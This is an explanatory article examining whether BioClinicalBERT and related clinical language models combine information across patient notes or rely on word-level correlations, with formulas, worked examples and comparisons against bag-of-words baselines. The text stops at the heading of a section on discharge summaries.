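# Do clinical language models such as BioClinicalBERT read the whole patient, or rely on correlations that fail in subgroups?

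## What BioClinicalBERT is and what is in dispute

BioClinicalBERT is a language model for medical text. It converts a passage from a patient's record into a list of numbers, and a much simpler component converts those numbers into a prediction, such as the patient's chance of dying in hospital or of going home tomorrow. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) released it for anyone to use in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, and researchers have since applied it to problems from emergency triage to suicide prevention. Its predictions are often good, but people disagree about why.

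Suppose an emergency department runs the model on this invented triage note: "Dizzy since morning. BP 98/60, usually 160s. Started amlodipine last week. Lives alone. No chest pain." The model predicts a high risk of death or intensive care within a day. A doctor would probably connect the fall in blood pressure to the amlodipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, and wonder about the dose. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model did something similar, combining the fall, the drug, the dizziness and the home situation into an estimate for this patient. The score may be high only because low pressures and the word "dizzy" went with bad outcomes across the training data, whatever else those notes contained.

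In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024) used 174,393 emergency admissions at Salford Royal Hospital in England to train BioClinicalBERT to predict death or critical care within 24 hours. When given the triage note along with vital signs and blood tests, the model far outperformed the points score that British hospitals compute from vital signs. It also beat versions of itself that had no notes. The researchers guessed that the notes were "likely capturing patients' social context and diagnostic severity", which is the whole-patient reading. They did not include a word-counting model in the comparison, so the gain shows that triage notes contain information missing from the structured fields, but not whether a model has to read the notes in context to extract it.

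### Clinical notes and two ways of reading them

A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes in a patient's electronic record to describe symptoms, history, findings, diagnosis and plan. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes notes from radiology and pathology reports, which follow more standard forms. Notes are messier, with many incomplete sentences, misspellings and private shorthand. An ordinary note is "Pt c/o SOB, ?PE", which means the patient complains of shortness of breath and may have a clot in the lung.

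An older way to make predictions from such text is a bag-of-words model, which uses the number of times each word occurs and ignores word order. "Chest pain, no fever" and "fever, no chest pain" are the same input to it. Most versions used in practice also count short phrases. In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) counted single words and two-word phrases in the notes of 27,241 US veterans. Counting two-word phrases distinguishes the two examples above, because only the first contains "no fever" and only the second contains "no chest", so a model based on counts can capture some of what people loosely call context.

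Raw counts give too much weight to words that appear in almost every document. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by favouring words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. In its simplest form, a word's weight is $n \times \ln(N/d)$, where $n$ is its count in this note, $N$ is the number of notes and $d$ is the number of notes that contain it. In a collection of 10,000 notes, a single mention of "patient", which appears in 9,000 of them, gets a weight of about 0.1, compared with 4.6 for a single mention of "hypotensive", which appears in 100.

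BioClinicalBERT is one of a newer family of contextual models, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. Earlier word vectors, as Alsentzer and colleagues explain, combined all of a word's senses into one fixed list of numbers. A contextual model computes a new list each time the word appears, so it can represent "discharge" differently when it means leaving the hospital and when it means fluid from a wound. A risk prediction built on the model may still not use that difference.

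### Where the model came from

BioClinicalBERT was trained in three stages. Google trained the original BERT, released in 2018, on books and Wikipedia. BioBERT continued that training on biomedical abstracts and papers. Alsentzer and colleagues then trained BioBERT further on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, one of a family of public, de-identified record datasets from a single Boston hospital. This last stage took roughly 18 days on one graphics card, which they gave as one reason for sharing the model.

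All of this is pretraining, which is general training on raw text before the model is trained for a specific task. The training program hides some of the words in a passage and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. Given "started on ____ for high blood pressure", the model should come to favour the names of suitable drugs. Pretraining doesn't use patient outcomes. The passages were at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so the training on hospital notes never required the model to link two facts a page apart.

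The 2019 release had four versions, each starting from either BERT or BioBERT and trained further on either all notes or discharge summaries only. The name BioClinicalBERT, often written Bio_ClinicalBERT, refers to the version that started from BioBERT and was trained on all notes. On a test of whether one medical sentence follows from another, it reached 82.7 percent accuracy, against 80.8 for BioBERT and 77.6 for BERT. It was slightly better than BioBERT on one task of finding medical terms in text, level with it on a second, and no better at finding names and other identifying details. None of the five tasks involved predicting what later happened to a patient. The sentence test is some evidence that the model relates statements to each other, but only within a pair of sentences, which is far less text than the notes from a hospital stay. Alsentzer and colleagues listed as a limitation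 that all their notes came from intensive care at a single institution.

In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020) describe a different model with nearly the same name. They worked at the same time as the Alsentzer team and also used MIMIC-III, but they pretrained on longer passages and built the model to predict one outcome, readmission to hospital within 30 days. Papers mix up the two names, so a result reported for "ClinicalBERT" may come from either model. For example, the model description in *A pre-trained language model approach for triaging surgical patients* has the heading "Bio_ClinicalBERT (ClinicalBERT)", and the "Clinical BERT" in *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* is the Alsentzer model.

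To predict an outcome, researchers usually fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as several thousand admission notes, each marked with whether the patient survived. The alternative is to leave the model frozen and feed the numbers it produces to a separate classifier. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) reports that a newer clinical encoder scored 0.526 after fine-tuning and 0.420 when frozen, on a scale explained below. A small neural network trained directly on the notes scored 0.450, better than the frozen encoder. Levy and colleagues tested a frozen BioClinicalBERT, so a poor result there is little evidence of how well a fine-tuned one can perform.

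### Measuring a prediction

Three measures come up constantly in this literature, and they can disagree.

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and chance is 0.5. *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using ClinicalT5* reports an AUROC of 0.714 for the Huang model on discharge summaries, so the model scores a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted about 71% of the time.

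AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. If 50 patients deteriorate and the model flags 100, including 40 of the 50, precision is 0.40 and recall is 0.80. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between the two across all thresholds, and its chance level is the proportion of patients who have the outcome. It is more informative than AUROC when the outcome is rare, so Watson and colleagues made it their main measure, under the name average precision. In the Salford data, about 5 percent of patients had a critical event. Adding vital signs, blood tests and other structured data to BioClinicalBERT's triage notes and demographics raised its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.97 and its AUPRC from 0.55 to 0.92.

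Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients given a 20 percent risk by a model, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles everyone's predicted risk. None of the three measures, computed over all patients together, shows what a prediction was based on.

### How much such models are still used

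BioClinicalBERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use it regularly, often as a baseline for newer models. In the past year or so they have used it to sort surgical patients for anesthesia clinics, to predict intensive-care outcomes and, in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech*, to look for signs of dementia in transcribed speech. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies from 2020 to late 2024 and found that 35 used fine-tuning and 17 relied on prompting a generative model. They attribute the continued use of BERT-type models to how easily hospitals can run them on their own machines.

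Generative models have been gaining on encoders. On short, abbreviated ambulance notes in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), the generative model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.56 on macro F1 and the encoder ModernBERT scored 0.49. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and averages the result across categories. In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, however, a medical encoder beat Llama-based models at picking medical terms out of text and ran at least 23 times faster.

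Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a direct successor, BioClinical ModernBERT, which takes in up to 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BioClinicalBERT's 512. They used 20 clinical datasets to avoid relying on a single hospital, but by their own token counts, more than 97 percent of the clinical text still comes from MIMIC. Like BioClinicalBERT, it learns by predicting hidden words, largely in the same hospital's notes, so the dispute applies to it too.

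None of the 226 cancer studies that Kayira and colleagues reviewed measured the effect of its system in real clinical practice. The review covered all kinds of software for reading notes, up to March 2024.

### The two claims

The case that clinical language models read the whole patient starts from Huang and colleagues' argument that clinical notes are long and their words interdependent, so methods that count words or look only at nearby words miss relations between distant parts of the text. A model that relates every word to every other should recover those relations, and if it then predicts better, they are a natural explanation. Levy and colleagues credit such models with "a more nuanced understanding of clinical narratives than traditional lexical methods", though in their own data the advantage over counting words was small and inconsistent. *Finding the best trade-off between performance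 and interpretability*, a study of length of stay, found that the words "present", "past" and "history" weighed heavily in BioClinicalBERT's predictions, and suggested that the model was picking up the patient's medical history. That may be so, but "past medical history" is also a standard heading in hospital notes, and the same study cautions that keywords need checking in context.

Other researchers have examined which words drive the predictions and are less impressed. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT to predict which spine surgery patients would go home the next day. Among the words that raised the predictions most were "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". If a surgeon has already written "likely home tomorrow", a model that repeats the forecast has learned little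 about recovery. Cho and colleagues call such cues shortcut-like. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably where the model will be used. A surgeon's plan is still good evidence of when a patient will leave, and Cho and colleagues concede that some of this language is legitimate clinical planning.

The correlation claim covers more than leaked decisions. It is also that, even if a model does well on average, the relation it has learned is wrong in some groups of patients. Low blood pressure may be associated with death across a hospital's patients, but in someone who has just started treatment for hypertension, a fall in blood pressure can mean that the drug is working. A subgroup-dependent signal is a finding like this, whose relation to the outcome differs in size or direction between subgroups. A subgroup is any set of patients with a shared feature,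 such as age, diagnosis, treatment, sex or ethnicity.

### Three questions that can be tested

Put as "holistic or statistical", the dispute cannot be settled, because every trained predictor is statistical. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit past outcomes, and logistic regression on word counts does the same with fewer weights. If BioClinicalBERT did set the amlodipine beside the fall in blood pressure, it would do so because that combination had gone with particular outcomes in the training notes. A model can be statistical through and through and still use holistic information, meaning information about a patient that depends on combining several parts of a note and that no single word carries. Three narrower questions have answers that an experiment could find:

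1. Does the prediction depend on word order and surrounding text? If scrambling the words of a note leaves the risk score where it was, the score did not come from reading sentences.
2. Does the prediction combine facts from across the note, or only add them up?
3. Do the relations that the model has learned hold within subgroups, or only over all patients together?

Algebra makes the second question precise. Let $f$ be 1 if the note reports a fall in blood pressure and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 if it reports a new blood pressure drug and 0 otherwise. If a model only adds the effects of the two facts, its risk score before conversion to a probability is $b_0 + b_1 f + b_2 g$, and a fall in blood pressure changes the score by $b_1$ in every patient. A model that combines the two facts has a further term, $b_3 fg$. With $b_1 = 1.2$ and $b_3 = -1.0$, a fall in blood pressure raises the score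 by 1.2 in a patient without the new drug and by 0.2 in a patient with it.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A decision tree trained on word counts can split first on "hypotensive" and then on "amlodipine", which combines facts without using word order. A contextual model might handle "no chest pain" correctly but then only add up the effects of separate phrases. A model that uses word order and combines facts may still have learned a combination that misleads in some group. For example, it may have learned that a fall after a new drug is harmless, when in frail patients over 85 it often results in a broken hip. A word-count model would do better for those patients if the words it relied on meant the same thing at every age. If those patients make up one in twenty of the test set, the error will barely change the overall AUROC.

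## How the model turns a clinical note into a risk score

As their last step, a bag-of-words model and BioClinicalBERT both multiply a list of numbers by a list of weights, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. In the bag-of-words model each number is the count of one word, while in BioClinicalBERT each number can depend on the whole passage.

### Adding up word counts

The usual bag-of-words predictor is logistic regression. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of the outcome and $n_j$ the number of times word $j$ occurs in the note. Then

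$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + \dots + w_m n_m$$

The left side is the log-odds, $b_0$ is the intercept, and $w_j$ is the amount that each occurrence of word $j$ adds to the log-odds. Huang and colleagues used this model as a baseline, with the 5,000 most frequent words. If "hypotension" (low blood pressure) has a weight of 0.8, each mention multiplies the odds by about 2.2, whatever else the note contains.

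The note "hypotension resolved, no fever" describes a patient who had low blood pressure but no fever, and "fever resolved, no hypotension" describes the reverse. Both notes contain the same four words once each, so the formula gives them the same risk whatever its weights.

Counting two-word phrases solves this case, as it did the earlier chest pain example, because only the first note contains "no fever". But two-word phrases miss links between words that are slightly farther apart. In "no fever, chills or hypotension", "no" applies to hypotension, but the only two-word phrase that contains "hypotension" is "or hypotension". The counts can also lose the order of events. "BP high, then BP low, then BP stable" and "BP low, then BP high, then BP stable" contain the same two-word phrases the same number of times, although the pressure fell in one patient and rose in the other.

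Three-word phrases would separate those two, but a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million pairs and 125 billion triples. Most of them never occur in the training notes, so the model cannot learn weights for them. No phrase of practical length would link a blood pressure on the first line of a note to a drug on the tenth.

### From text to vectors

BioClinicalBERT has the same design as the original BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and the tokenizer splits other words into pieces. The pieces are based on letter statistics and often don't match the meaningful parts of medical words. For example, BERT splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", which breaks up the suffix "-itis", meaning inflammation (*Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings*, 2019). This doesn't necessarily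 do much harm, because later layers can recombine the pieces. Using a vocabulary made from hospital notes would require repeating the pretraining from the start.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a learned list of 768 numbers. It adds a second embedding for the token's position in the passage and a third for which passage the token belongs to, which is used in tasks that compare two passages. The position embedding lets the model use word order. Without it, the two notes about hypotension and fever would enter the model as the same set of vectors and get the same score, as they do with word counts.

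### Self-attention

The central operation is self-attention, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of all the others. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every token's key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation for all tokens at once:

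$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

- $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.
- $QK^{T}$ is a square table of match scores. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key.
- $d_k$ is the length of a key, which is 64 in BERT. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and very large scores would slow down learning, so the formula divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$.
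- Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating every score and dividing by the row's total.

Suppose that in "hypotension resolved, no fever" the scaled scores for the query of "resolved" are 2 for "hypotension", 1 for "resolved" itself, and 0 for "no" and "fever". This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the comma. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The new vector for "resolved" therefore comes mostly from the value of "hypotension", and later layers can treat it as "resolved hypotension". In the other note, the new vector for "resolved" would come mostly from the value of "fever".

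BERT does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices each time. Each of these 12 computations is called an attention head. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately and passes the results to the next layer. The version of BERT behind BioClinicalBERT has 12 layers, 144 heads in total and about 110 million weights.

The feed-forward network can combine facts as the $b_3 fg$ term did earlier, where $f$ stands for a fall in blood pressure and $g$ for a new blood pressure drug. If attention has brought both facts into one token's vector, a unit that computes $\max(0, f+g-1)$ outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which equals the product $fg$. BERT uses a smoother function but can approximate the same product. Logistic regression on word counts has no such unit, so someone would have to add the product by hand.

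Self-attention connects any two tokens in the passage within one layer, however far apart they are. Older recurrent networks read one word after another, so they have to retain information from the first word through every step to the last. Vaswani and colleagues argue that self-attention's shorter paths make relations between distant words easier to learn.

However, self-attention can also be used to spot words, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. They gave their model a sentence about a patient with acute and chronic heart failure and sepsis, and plotted the attention weights of one head. The head put high weight on "acute" and "chronic" whichever word supplied the query. The researchers compare this to a bag-of-words computation. This is only one head out of 144, so it is weak evidence about the whole model.

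### From the passage to a probability

BERT puts a special classification token in front of every passage. It stands for no word, but it takes part in self-attention like any other token, so by the last layer its vector can contain information from the whole passage. This vector $h$, again 768 numbers, is the summary that goes to the classifier. Alsentzer and colleagues used a single linear layer for classification. For a yes-or-no outcome, that amounts to

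$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{768} h_{768}$$

The last step is logistic regression again, with the entries of $h$ in place of the word counts, so it is still additive. Any combining of facts has to happen earlier, when the encoder (everything up to $h$) computes the summary.

Fine-tuning sets the weights. For each training patient, let $y$ be 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The loss is

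$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

If a patient died, the loss is 0.11 if the model had predicted a risk of 0.9 and 2.30 if it had predicted 0.1. The training program changes all the weights in the encoder and the classifier in small steps that reduce the average loss. Huang and colleagues went through their training data three times.

Before fine-tuning, $h$ is a poor summary. BERT's pretraining used it only to predict whether the second of two passages actually followed the first, and Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning. This is another reason not to judge the model by its frozen version.

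### Notes longer than the window

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and many notes are longer. Physician notes in MIMIC-III average 1,874 tokens (Alsaidi, Vincent and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification*). Discharge notes can reach 10,000 tokens (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length*).

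The simplest remedy is truncation, which keeps the first 512 tokens and drops the rest. To test how this affects prediction, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the Alsentzer model to predict readmission within 30 days from a single window of text, which they moved through the discharge note in 11 steps. Windows at the beginning and end predicted best, and those centred between 20 and 50 percent of the way through were clearly worse. Taking half the tokens from each end gave an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.845 for the beginning alone. So truncation harms prediction less than the amount of dropped text suggests, at least for readmission. But a model that predicts well from the opening and closing paragraphs of a discharge note still hasn't read everything the note records about the patient.

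Another option is to keep only selected sentences. In *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020), a ClinicalBERT model fine-tuned on selected sentences, cut off at 400 tokens, performed about as well as logistic regression.

Chunking uses all the text. Huang and colleagues join a patient's notes together, cut them into $n$ chunks that fit the window, and run the model on each chunk separately. They then pool the $n$ probabilities into one:

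$$P = \frac{P_{\max} + P_{\text{mean}}\, n/c}{1 + n/c}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the highest probability from any chunk, $P_{\text{mean}}$ is the average, and $c$ is a constant that Huang and colleagues set to 2 after trying values on separate validation data. The formula includes the maximum because many chunks contain nothing relevant to readmission and would dilute an average. It also includes the average because one chunk may score high by accident. This is more likely when there are more chunks, so the weight on the average grows with $n$. With four chunks at 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the pooled risk is $(0.8 + 0.3 \times 2)/3$, or about 0.47. Huang and colleagues report that the formula beat a plain average by 3 to 8 percent.

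The trouble is that each chunk gets its probability without any information from the others. Suppose a fall in blood pressure is in chunk A and the new prescription for amlodipine is in chunk B. Chunk A scores 0.6 with the fall and 0.2 without it. Chunk B scores 0.2 with the drug and 0.1 without it. The formula gives these patient-level risks:

| | Fall in blood pressure | No fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
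| New drug | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| No new drug | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.300 |

The fall adds 0.3 to the risk whether or not the patient has just started the drug. The model can't account for the drug changing what the fall means, as a doctor might, because self-attention never compares tokens from different chunks. The maximum allows a crude interaction, since a chunk's score counts for more when it is the highest, but this depends only on the scores and not on which facts produced them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their pooling "may not capture correlations within long notes".

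Pooling vectors keeps more information than pooling probabilities. Alsaidi and colleagues cut notes into overlapping windows and took the average and maximum of each vector entry across the windows. A separate classifier used both to decide whether a note belonged to a given patient. This reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.94 when BERT processed only 512 tokens of each note. A non-linear classifier can combine facts from different windows if the pooled vectors retain them. But the encoder still processes each window separately, and matching notes to patients may require little more than recognising the same conditions and drugs in both.

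### Blood pressure as text

Even within one window, BioClinicalBERT handles numbers awkwardly. *Phenotyping in clinical text with unsupervised numerical reasoning for patient stratification* (Tanwar, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) quotes a typical line: "temperature 97.5, blood pressure 124/55, pulse 79". BERT's tokenizer splits at punctuation, so "124/55" becomes at least three tokens: "124", the slash and "55". The model learned embeddings for these tokens the same way it learned them for words, so nothing in the input shows that 124 is one more than 123.

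A change in a measurement is even harder for the model to handle. The earlier triage note has "BP 98/60, usually 160s". To use the fall, the model has to link 98 and "160s" as values of the same measurement, put them in order of time, and represent a drop of about 60.

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that subword tokenizers are designed to compress text, whereas a numeral's meaning depends on its digits and their places. Some newer model families make each digit a separate token, which improved arithmetic in controlled experiments.

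Embeddings keep some information about a number's size. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, tested whether a number's value could be recovered from its embedding. Older word vectors encoded magnitude accurately up to 1,000, a range that includes any blood pressure reading. Embeddings built from single characters were the most accurate, and BERT was less exact. However, these were synthetic tests on numbers and lists, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) points out that numbers rarely appear in isolation in real applications.

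Tanwar and colleagues tested how well a ClinicalBERT interprets numbers in real notes. They fine-tuned it on 535 hospital records to detect clinical findings, then tested it on 322 findings from other records, each of which depended on a number, such as fever from "temperature of 102°F". The model found 18 percent of them. A method that looked up each measurement's normal range in a table found 75 percent, though with more false alarms. This method also missed low blood oxygen in a patient on extra oxygen, because it treated an oxygen saturation of 97% as normal.

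Other designs represent a number's size explicitly. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020) describes a BERT retrained with every number in scientific notation, so that 314.1 becomes the digits 3141 and an exponent of 2. It did about as well as ordinary BERT on standard language tasks. Models of structured records can avoid digits entirely. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each vital sign with a label for the tenth of the training values it falls into. A systolic pressure of 98 would become something like "systolic pressure, lowest tenth". This makes low values easy to recognise, but changes within a tenth are lost.

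Much larger generative models also have difficulty with numbers in notes. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them on series of vital signs from MIMIC-IV, written either as structured data or in the style of real notes. On the note-style text, GPT-5, now an older model, found a requested value 98.75 percent of the time. It correctly answered 72 percent of questions about when a value was highest, lowest or first past a threshold, and 62 percent of those that required counting abnormal readings. When the same data were structured, these two scores were 87 and 79 percent. For nearly all the models, the hardest comparison was finding the first time a value fell below a threshold, which is how a drop in blood pressure would show up. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues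 traced to formatting, and "BP 98/60" has both. None of the 17 models was a BERT-type encoder, so the results are only indirect evidence about BioClinicalBERT.

### What a longer window changes

Newer encoders accept much longer text. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) presents a model that accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BioClinicalBERT. (BioClinical ModernBERT, by Sounack and colleagues, is a different model built from the same general-purpose one.) The main obstacle was the size of the table of match scores, which has an entry for every pair of tokens, so 16 times the length means 256 times the entries. Clinical ModernBERT computes the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. It also processed 100,000 texts faster than BioClinicalBERT, which took about 1.6 times as long.

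When the whole note fits in one window, self-attention can relate the fall in blood pressure to the amlodipine. It is harder to show that a longer window improves predictions. In classifying emergency department records, Clinical ModernBERT reached an AUROC of 0.977 and BioClinicalBERT 0.968. But those records average 279 tokens, so most also fit in BioClinicalBERT's shorter window, and the gain probably comes from newer training data or other design changes. Clinical Longformer, with a 4,096-token window, scored 0.964, slightly below BioClinicalBERT.

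Lee and colleagues tested long documents, but only on the task of finding names and medical terms in text. On the dataset with the longest documents, which averaged 5,134 tokens, Clinical ModernBERT scored 0.966 on F1, a combination of precision and recall, and BioClinicalBERT scored 0.928. A model can recognise a drug name mostly from the words near it, so these scores aren't evidence that the model connects facts pages apart.

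The readmission study by Zheng and colleagues addresses the question more directly. Clinical Longformer reached an AUROC of 0.864 from the beginning of the discharge note, compared with 0.845 for the Alsentzer model. Even this gain of about 0.02, with eight times as much text, may come from the model simply adding up more facts.

Alsaidi and colleagues found that BERT with short, overlapping windows matched notes to patients better than a general-purpose Longformer. They report the Longformer's AUROC as 0.85 in one place and 0.92 in another, both below BERT's 0.96.

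### What the model can represent and what it learns

BioClinicalBERT's architecture allows it to distinguish "hypotension resolved" from "no hypotension", and to treat a fall in blood pressure differently when a new drug appears in the same window of text. Whether a fine-tuned model does either depends on training. The training loss is calculated only from predicted probabilities and outcomes, so a model that combines facts and one that spots particular words have the same loss if they fit the outcomes equally well.

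Rare combinations also have little effect on the loss. Suppose 40 of 10,000 training notes describe a fall in blood pressure just after a new drug. The true risk in those patients is 5 percent, but a model that only adds up the facts predicts 20 percent. Learning the combination would lower the expected loss by 0.094 for each of the 40 patients, or by about 0.0004 averaged over all 10,000. By comparison, if 5 percent of all patients have the outcome, a model that ignores the notes and predicts 5 percent for everyone has an average loss of 0.20. Training might still pick up the combination, but a slightly better weight for one common word could reduce the loss by more. Real datasets often contain few outcomes to learn from. Huang and colleagues had 2,963 readmissions for a model with more than 100 million weights.

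To find out what a trained model uses, researchers therefore change its input, for example by shuffling the words, and check whether the output changes. Tanwar and colleagues did this by changing a single number. They tested another BERT-based model, trained on labelled notes, which found 63 percent of the findings that depended on numbers and so appeared to interpret them fairly well. Given "patient has a temperature of 102°F", it correctly predicted fever. When they changed 102 to 91, which is dangerously cold, it still predicted fever, so it had evidently learned to do so without using the size of the number. They attribute this to the training data, where they counted 8,387 cases of fever and 5,275 of hypothermia, but that ratio is only 1.6 to 1, so it may not be the whole explanation.

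## Does it predict better than word counts?

Much of the argument that clinical language models read the whole patient relies on comparing BioClinicalBERT with a bag-of-words model trained on the same notes. When both models are given the same text and trained adequately, BioClinicalBERT's AUROC is usually only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, and sometimes no higher. The model's use of context is only one of several possible explanations for a gain of that size.

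### Hospital admission from triage notes

The largest comparison used very short notes. Patel, Timsina and colleagues (2024), in *Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and BERT (Large Language Model) Approaches*, collected the notes that triage nurses wrote about 1,391,988 adults at five emergency departments of the Mount Sinai system in New York. The models had to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT and fitted a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights, using patients from four of the hospitals, and tested both on patients from the fifth, in Queens. They also tried boosted decision trees on word counts and a recurrent network. The AUROCs in Queens were as follows:

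| Training patients | BioClinicalBERT | TF-IDF with logistic regression | Recurrent network | Boosted trees on word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| About 1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

BioClinicalBERT led the logistic regression by 0.01 at every training set size, though because of rounding the true lead could be anywhere from just above zero to just under 0.02. More data helped the logistic regression about as much. It reached 0.84 with a million patients, the same score BioClinicalBERT reached with 100,000. The recurrent network can also use word order, but it did worse than TF-IDF on the two smaller training sets and only matched it on the largest.

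The median note had 19 words, so BioClinicalBERT's 512-token limit can't have hurt its performance. But a note that short gives the model little context to use, and some single words predict admission on their own, so a word count can use them too. The odds of admission were 3.6 times as high when the note contained "weakness", and the same was true for "sent". "Sent" probably comes from phrases such as "sent from nursing home" or "sent by cardiologist", which suggest that someone had already decided the patient needed a hospital.

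BioClinicalBERT missed more admissions than the logistic regression but raised fewer false alarms, because the two models used different cut-offs. With a million training patients, BioClinicalBERT flagged 39 percent of the patients whom the hospital went on to admit and 4 percent of the others, while the logistic regression flagged 71 percent and 20 percent. Patel and colleagues then retrained BioClinicalBERT on data in which they had repeated the admitted patients to balance the two groups. It now flagged 75 percent of the admitted patients and 22 percent of the others. Its AUROC was still 0.85, so it ranked patients about as well as before.

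### Anesthesia risk from longer notes

Before an operation, an anesthesiologist grades the patient's general health from class I (healthy) to class V (unlikely to survive without the operation). In *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, Chung, Fong and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict this grade from the preoperative notes of 38,566 patients in Seattle, merging classes IV and V. They compared BioClinicalBERT with two TF-IDF models and with fastText, which averages the learned vectors of a note's words and passes the average to a linear classifier.

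Although fastText is a neural model, it only adds up words. If $v_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th of $N$ words and $w$ is the classifier's weights for one class, the score for that class, apart from a constant, is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w \cdot v_i$$

In FastText, each word contributes the fixed amount $w \cdot v_i$, whatever the words around it. FastText can also learn vectors for short phrases, which add their own fixed amounts. So it is close to a bag-of-words model, but it learns its weights differently.

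Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison on separate sections of the note. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the classes:

| Text | Median words | BioClinicalBERT | fastText | Better TF-IDF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3 | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.741 |
| Procedure | 5 | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.751 |
| Past history | 28 | 0.737 | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| History of present illness | 86 | 0.814 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
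| Review of systems | 87 | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Medications | 145 | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.781 |
| First 512 tokens of the note | – | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Full note | 727 | 0.843 | 0.865 | 0.850 |

With the full note available, fastText predicted best, and a TF-IDF model also beat BioClinicalBERT, which still used only the first 512 tokens. When fastText was limited to the same 512 tokens, the two tied. BioClinicalBERT scored 0.001 higher, but its own scores in the last two rows differ by 0.002 even though its input text was the same, so that lead is not meaningful. Chung and colleagues report nearly all such differences as statistically significant, but they calculated this from resamples of 100,000 cases each, drawn from a test set of only 12,184, which makes the scores look more certain than they are.

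The results on separate sections are better evidence that context helps. BioClinicalBERT's largest lead over fastText, 0.023, was on the history of present illness, where the clinician tells the patient's story in prose. It had no lead on the medication list. A model that uses context should show this pattern, because a story contains negations and a sequence of events, which a list of drugs mostly lacks. But prose also varies more in wording and spelling, which would favor a model that has learned more words. The lead disappeared once fastText had the rest of the first 512 tokens as well.

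Chung and colleagues explain the benefit of longer text by comparing a patient's overall condition to "the sum of many weaker but synergistic signals". FastText, which gave the best result in the study, can add up these signals, although capturing any synergy between them would require a model that combines facts.

### Death and readmission from discharge summaries

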